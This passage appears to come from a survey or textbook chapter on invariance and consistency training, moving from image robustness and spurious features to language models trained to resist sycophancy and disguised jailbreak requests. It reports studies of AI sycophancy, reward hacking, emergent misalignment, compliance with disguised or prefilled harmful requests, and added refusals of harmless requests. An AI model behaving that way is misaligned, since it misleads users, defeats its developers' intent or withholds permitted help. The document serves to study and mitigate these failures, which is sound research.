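
In the crossing example at the start, a model learned that "dark means pedestrian". Training it on night photographs of animals with a label of 50% would weaken that rule. It would also weaken the model's reliance on useful features that animals share with people, such as the shape of legs, so α has to be small enough for the labelled photographs to preserve that reliance.

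### Pseudo-labels and similarity

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, use a loss much closer to the one for agreement. Their aim was resistance to tiny, deliberately misleading changes, and their method has three steps:

1. Train a model on the labelled images.
2. Use its answers as labels for a pool of outside images. These are called *pseudo-labels*.
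3. Train a new model on both sets, with a penalty for changing its answer when an attacker alters the image slightly.

For an image x with label or pseudo-label ŷ, the loss is

−log p(ŷ | x) + β · max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)),

where p(x) is the model's set of class probabilities, x′ ranges over slightly altered versions of x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. On the pool, the first term keeps the new model close to the old one's answers, and the second requires agreement without using a label.

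The pool contained about 500,000 images, collected in a few hours by searching the web for words related to the CIFAR-10 classes. A model trained on CIFAR-10 labelled 68% of them correctly. Adding the images raised accuracy under attack to 58.8%, compared with 55.4% for a leading method that used no extra images and 57.4% for one based on pretraining.

Their theory says how similar the pool has to be. Suppose there are two classes, with average features μ₁ and μ₂ in the original data and m₁ and m₂ in the pool. The mismatch is

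r = max(‖m₁ − μ₁‖, ‖m₂ − μ₂‖) / ‖m₁ − m₂‖.

If the pool's classes are 10 units apart and each centre is 1 unit from the original, r is 0.1. Under the paper's assumptions, the error under attack is at most 1% if r is small enough (the limit is at most ¼) and the pool has enough images. Once r reaches ½, the worst-case error is at least 49%, which is almost as bad as guessing. If both centres in the pool move 5 units in the same direction along the line between them, for example, a boundary halfway between the pool's classes passes through the centre of one of the original classes.

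In an experiment with house numbers, Deng and colleagues added noise to the outside images, and the benefit shrank as the noise grew, which fits the theory. However, they also prove that in one special case, a pool whose classes are closer together gives more robustness than the same amount of data from the original distribution, because it has a regularizing effect.

The similarity condition exists largely because pseudo-labels become unreliable on unfamiliar images. A loss that only enforces agreement doesn't require the pool to contain any of the model's classes, so it may work with a less similar pool.

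### When more data hurts

*The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) shows that the same kind of outside data can help or harm, depending on the amount. As the number of out-of-distribution samples in the training set grew, error on the target task first fell and then rose. This happened on datasets built from handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and two collections of images in different styles.

A simple average shows how this can happen. Suppose the city has 10 measurements of some quantity at the target site, each with a variance of 1. Measurements from elsewhere are equally noisy but 0.4 too high on average. If the city pools n target measurements with m others, the expected squared error is

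(0.4m / (n + m))² + 1 / (n + m).

The first part is the error from the mismatch, and the second is the error from noise. With no outside measurements, the total error is 0.100. Adding 5 outside measurements lowers it to 0.084, because the reduction in noise outweighs the mismatch. Adding 40 raises it to 0.122, and it approaches 0.160 as the number grows without limit. Finding the best number in a real task requires some labelled target data, which the city lacks.

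*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) also found limited success with unlabelled data on realistic shifts. It added unlabelled data that a developer could realistically obtain to eight of the ten WILDS datasets, and tested three kinds of method: making features alike across domains, training on the model's own answers, and learning from the images without labels. Unlabelled data can contain direct information about the new setting, and unrelated images contain less, so the city should not expect unrelated images to do better without a well-chosen transformation.

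### Finding unstable features in a trained model

Sometimes nobody knows which transformation a model should ignore. For tables of data, Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, propose a way to look for spurious features in a model that is already trained. It requires data from at least three environments, such as hospitals, and works as follows:

1. Choose one environment as the reference.
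2. In each of the others, replace one feature with random values of that feature from the reference, and leave the other features alone.
3. Record the average size of the change in the model's output.
4. Divide the variance of these averages across environments by the square of their mean.

Suppose that replacing patients' ages changes a risk score by an average of 2 points in each of three hospitals. The variance across hospitals divided by the squared mean is then zero, so age is classed as stable. If replacing a scanner reading changes the score by an average of 1, 2 and 3 points in the three hospitals, the variance is ⅔ and the mean is 2, so the ratio is about 0.17. This variation suggests that the scanners have different settings and that the model relies on them.

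For a linear model, Vlontzos and colleagues prove that the result is zero for causes of the label and positive for spurious features. The proof assumes that the causes have the same distribution in every environment and that the environments differ from the reference by unequal amounts. The first assumption rules out much ordinary covariate shift. For example, if one hospital has older patients, the result for age is positive even though age affects their health.

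In the linear case, the size of the model's weight also cancels out, so the result depends only on how much the feature's distribution differs between environments. Calling a shifting feature spurious relies on the assumption about causes.

The tests on real data gave weak evidence. The researchers counted 8 of the 12 features in a bicycle-rental dataset as causes. Of the seven features that the best versions ranked as most stable, 75% were causes on average, compared with 67% for a random choice. On a wine dataset, the best versions reached 57%, compared with 55% at random. The bicycle data also violated the assumption that causes don't shift, because average temperature, one of the causes, differed by 6 to 9 °C between environments.

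The method identifies suspicious features but doesn't change the model. Developers could have an expert check those features, then make pairs of rows that differ only in a feature confirmed to be spurious and train the model to give both rows in a pair the same prediction, again without labels. Doing the same with temperature would teach the model to ignore something that affects whether people cycle.

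## Can language models learn to ignore irrelevant changes to a prompt?

Prompts to a language model can also differ only in irrelevant ways. For example, two users might ask the same question, but one adds a guess at the answer. The guess changes the input but not the correct answer. If such guesses are more common in use than in training, the difference is a covariate shift. Rewording a question also changes the input without changing the correct response, and so does disguising a harmful request as fiction, because the model should refuse both versions.

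*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define it as a failure of invariance. If two prompts mean the same thing apart from the preference the user reveals, the answers should also mean the same thing. Each answer may look reasonable alone, so people can see the failure only by comparing them.

### Matching outputs or activations

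*Consistency training* teaches a model to treat an altered prompt like the clean one, much as the consistency losses described earlier do for images. For example, the clean prompt might be "What is 2 + 2? (A) 4, (B) 5", and the altered prompt might begin with "A math expert usually answers (B)." *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training for this consistency.

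*Output matching*, which James Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024 as bias-augmented consistency training, has two steps:

1. Ask the model the clean question and save its answer, here "(A)".
2. Fine-tune the model to give the saved answer to the altered prompt.

The loss is −log p(saved answer | altered prompt). If the expert's opinion lowers the probability of "(A)" to 0.3, the loss is 1.20. Once training raises that probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11.

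*Activation matching*, or activation consistency training, works on the numbers that each layer computes for each token (a word or part of a word). The loss is

average over t and l of ‖h_{t,l}(altered) − h⁰_{t,l}(clean)‖²,

where h_{t,l} is the list of numbers at token t and layer l, and h⁰ comes from the model before training. The average covers only the text that ends both prompts, here the question and its options. If the numbers at one position are (1.0, 0.2) for the clean prompt and (0.6, 0.5) for the altered one, that position contributes 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. The loss doesn't involve an answer. Training makes the model process the question as if nobody had mentioned the expert.

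Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether this could work by copying the clean prompt's activations into the model while it processed the altered prompt. A small model, Gemma 2 2B, then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. When they copied the activations of only one layer, the rate was 65%.

### Results on user opinions

They trained five Google models on multiple-choice questions in which the user prefers a wrong answer, then tested them on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Each cell gives the share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, then its accuracy without any suggestion:

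| Model | Before | Output matching | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 61.0% | 61.7% / 61.6% | 64.0% / 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 76.9% | 80.0% / 78.7% | 82.4% / 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 65.9% | 74.0% / 66.0% | 73.3% / 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 81.4% | 79.5% / 82.3% | 80.1% / 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 90.3% | 89.2% / 89.1% | 86.7% / 87.8% |

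Both methods raised the Gemma models' resistance to suggestions by about 10 to 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested with its reasoning mode off, already resisted most suggestions and gained much less.

Output matching and activation matching produced similar scores but changed the model internally in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, output matching moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, and activation matching hardly reduced the output-matching loss.

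### Results on harmful requests

For disguised harmful requests, Irpan and colleagues kept only training examples where the model refused the plain request but complied with the disguised one. Here output matching was far more effective:

| Model and training | Complied with disguised harmful requests | Answered harmless requests that look harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 67.8% | 98.1% |
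| Output matching | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| Activation matching | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, before | 76.4% | 97.1% |
| Output matching | 11.0% | 89.4% |
| Activation matching | 56.3% | 100.0% |

Output matching also made both models refuse more harmless requests. The last column is based on 105 requests, all chosen because they resemble harmful ones, so it overstates the effect on ordinary users. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce these refusals, but they did not test this. Combining both methods on Gemini gave about the same results as output matching alone.

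### Why use the model's own answers?

A developer could instead fine-tune on a fixed set of good answers. Irpan and colleagues argue against this because the developer's rules may have changed since the answers were written, and an older model's answers may be worse than the current model's. Targets that the current model generates from the clean prompts follow the current rules and match its current ability.

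The evidence for the second reason is mixed. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on sycophancy data with answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, lowered its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. For harmful requests, the old answers came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is only one generation older. The model trained on those answers responded to 87.5% of harmless requests, compared with 73.1% for the model trained on fresh answers, but it also complied with more harmful requests.

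### Training on answers to the altered prompt

Output matching also introduces a covariate shift. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In training, the model continues the saved answer, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, avoid this by letting the model answer the altered prompt during training. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, sees the clean prompt and scores every token that the student writes:

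δ = log p_student(token | altered prompt) − log p_teacher(token | clean prompt).

Both probabilities also depend on the answer so far. Suppose the student writes "(B)" with probability 0.6, while the teacher gives it 0.05. Then δ is about 2.5, and training makes "(B)" less likely. If the student writes "(A)" with probability 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.95, δ is about −0.9, and training makes "(A)" more likely.

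Across three models, the rate of choosing the user's wrong answer was 15.4% before training, 11.2% after ordinary output matching and 8.1% after the on-policy version. The test questions were new, but the altered prompts had the same format as in training.

Han and colleagues also trained a separate attacker against each model to find disguises that worked. On harmful requests held out from training, the attacker succeeded about 12% and 4% of the time against two Qwen models trained with ordinary output matching, and 0% and 1% of the time against the same models trained with the on-policy method. The two methods made a third model, gpt-oss-20b, about equally resistant.

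The larger benefit of on-policy training was that it better preserved the model's other abilities. Sycophancy training with the ordinary method lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores by 15 to 35 points on three tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, while the on-policy method lowered them by at most about 7. Training on harmful requests with the ordinary method reduced accuracy to single digits on all three tests. On-policy training takes more computation because the student model has to generate new answers at every step.

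### Other layers and other kinds of pressure

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah et al., 2026) introduces two methods that match other parts of the network. One matches attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The other matches the hidden values inside the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process tokens separately. Both methods reduced sycophancy more than output matching did.

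Methods that match internal values were less useful when the failure developed during the response. One example is a model that writes increasingly distressed replies after a user repeatedly rejects its work. Output matching almost eliminated this behavior, but all three methods that match internal values made it worse. Another example is an attack that supplies the first words of a compliant response. The prompts are identical in this case, so matching their internal values teaches the model almost nothing.

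Gautam and colleagues also tested whether training on one kind of pressure protects against others, using Gemma 3 27B. Lower is better in every column:

| Training | Sycophancy, relative to the original | Disguised harmful requests | Frustration, out of 10 | Added compliance when the attacker starts the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| User opinions, MLP matching | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
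| Disguised requests, output matching | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Repeated rejection, output matching | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

Training on disguised requests did not make this model comply with them less often, but it reduced sycophancy by more than half. Training on repeated rejection made the model much more likely to comply with harmful requests. The researchers suggest that it learned to respond calmly and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. Training a model to ignore one kind of pressure can therefore make it less safe under another. General ability barely changed in their tests, unlike in those by Han and colleagues.

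### Does the model learn when to trust a suggestion?

A user's suggestion is sometimes right, and Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested how four training methods handle this: output matching, activation matching, attention matching and *rate matching*. Rate matching uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested option about as often with the suggestion as without it. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 1,213 questions, with a suggestion at the start of each prompt.

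All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often, but they also reduced how often the models followed correct ones by about the same amount. On questions that the models answered wrongly on their own, the drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

The training objective explains much of this. Suppose the model wrongly answers "(A)" on its own, and the user correctly suggests "(B)". Output matching then trains the model to keep answering "(A)". Gemma's saved answer disagreed with the suggestion on 144 of the 239 training questions where the suggestion was correct.

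For a model that is unsure, ignoring the user can be a mistake even on average. Suppose it gives "(A)" a probability of 0.6 and "(B)" 0.4, and users who make a suggestion are right 80% of the time. After a user suggests "(B)", its probability should be

0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.73.

The correct answer to the question hasn't changed, but the user has given the model information about it. Gupta and colleagues trained models on answers shifted in this way, and on answers corrected with the true labels. In both cases, the models mostly became less resistant to wrong suggestions.

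The learned invariance was also narrow:

- It depended on position. At the end of the prompt, activation and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the harmful effect. Varying the position in training extended output matching's effect to the end, but on Llama it halved the effect at the start.
- It transferred less well to five other kinds of misleading cue, such as incorrect worked examples. On Llama, output matching barely changed how often the model followed these.
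- The attention heads that carry suggestions to the answer were still active. Resetting them to their values on the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors.

These models are small and give one-letter answers, so larger models that reason first may behave differently. Fine-tuning Gemma on its own answers to prompts without suggestions produced about two-thirds of the benefit of output matching on the trained cue. Much of that benefit therefore came from self-training rather than from pairing prompts.

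Other ways of reducing sycophancy have a similar drawback. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguish giving in to a user who merely insists from changing an answer in response to evidence. They trained models to prefer keeping a correct answer under pressure. On a fact-checking task, Llama-3.1-8B then gave in 33 points less often, but it also corrected its own mistakes 49 to 54 points less often when shown evidence. Training models both to resist pressure and to respond to evidence helped, but did not remove the conflict on every dataset.

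*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) attributes part of models' deference to a general tendency to update on new information in the prompt. If a test includes only wrong suggestions, a model that rejects only wrong suggestions will score the same as one that rejects all suggestions.

### Can consistency training entrench bad behaviour?

All these methods treat the model's behaviour on the clean prompt as the standard. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when that behaviour is bad. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, they built 108 deliberately misbehaving models from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their experiments had three stages:

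1. Fine-tune a model to misbehave in one particular way.
2. Have the misbehaving model generate its own training targets with a consistency method.
3. Train it on those targets and measure how often it misbehaves before and after.

The experiments covered four kinds of misbehaviour. The first was *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The second was *emergent misalignment*, which is broad bad behaviour that follows training on a narrow harmful task, such as giving risky financial advice. The third was reliance on a spurious feature in restaurant reviews. The fourth was *sycophancy*. The models were trained on conversations in which they confirmed users' correct answers to arithmetic problems, and the test measured how often they also confirmed wrong ones.

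The table gives the average change in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points, over 20 runs for each entry:

| Misbehaviour | Output matching | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious feature | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The same methods greatly reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of the 20 runs with activation matching and in 7 of the 20 with output matching, though the output matching result could be due to chance. Five other methods, most of which select or revise the model's own answers, also increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it.

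Africa and Mani's explanation is that consistency training strengthens stable behaviour and weakens unstable behaviour. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while the reward-hacking answers varied widely. When two Llama models of different sizes generated targets for the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares answers from two models rather than one model's answers to altered prompts.

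In a control experiment, fine-tuning a model on its own most likely answers, without selecting or revising them, also reduced reward hacking, by 7.1 points. It barely changed sycophancy (−0.7 points), whereas having the model revise its answers raised sycophancy by 7.8 points. These results suggest that training on self-generated text is enough to weaken unstable misbehaviour, while selecting or revising the answers strengthens sycophancy.

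That control doesn't explain the increase under output and activation matching, which involve no selection. For these methods, Africa and Mani point out that the models were often already sycophantic on clean prompts. But perfect matching would only make a model as sycophantic on altered prompts as on clean ones. If a model was sycophantic on 40% of clean prompts and 45% of altered ones, perfect matching would lower the rate on altered prompts to 40%. Sycophantic answers to clean prompts therefore explain a failure to reduce sycophancy more easily than an increase in it.

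### Does this apply to ordinary chat models?

Sycophancy increased mainly in base models, which are trained to predict text but not on human feedback. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1, but barely changed it (−0.2 points) in the versions already trained to follow instructions. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary chat models, whose clean answers were usually not sycophantic, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

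The objection therefore applies most strongly to developers who use consistency training before feedback training, or on a model that already has a stable fault. But chat models still need testing. On a separate test of harmful requests, the average compliance score of the deliberately misbehaving models rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. Fine-tuning in general may have caused some of this increase, since it can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless, as in the distillation experiments described earlier. Africa and Mani recommend correcting sycophancy before consistency training and testing for harmful behaviour again afterwards.

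### Who decides what is irrelevant?

Consistency training needs no labels for its loss, but somebody has to check that the model's answers to the clean prompts are good enough to copy. As with rotated images, a model that gives the same answer to both prompts has the same error rate on both. Irpan and colleagues did this check for harmful requests by discarding prompts that the model didn't already refuse. Checking answers to factual questions requires labels, at least for a sample.

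Someone has to choose which changes the model should ignore. Pres and colleagues argue that stating how two answers should be related is often easier than writing the correct answers, and that language models can help judge whether the relation holds. But the same detail can be irrelevant to one question and essential to another. A user's age shouldn't affect the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it may affect the right dose of a medicine.

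Consistent answers don't show that developers chose the right details for a model to ignore. A model that wrongly ignores the user's age will be consistent, and so will one that gives the same evasive reply to everything. Pres and colleagues suggest combining consistency training with ordinary training that rewards helpful and specific answers. Developers can also test the model on prompts where the added detail should change the answer, such as a correct suggestion from the user or a document that proves the model wrong.
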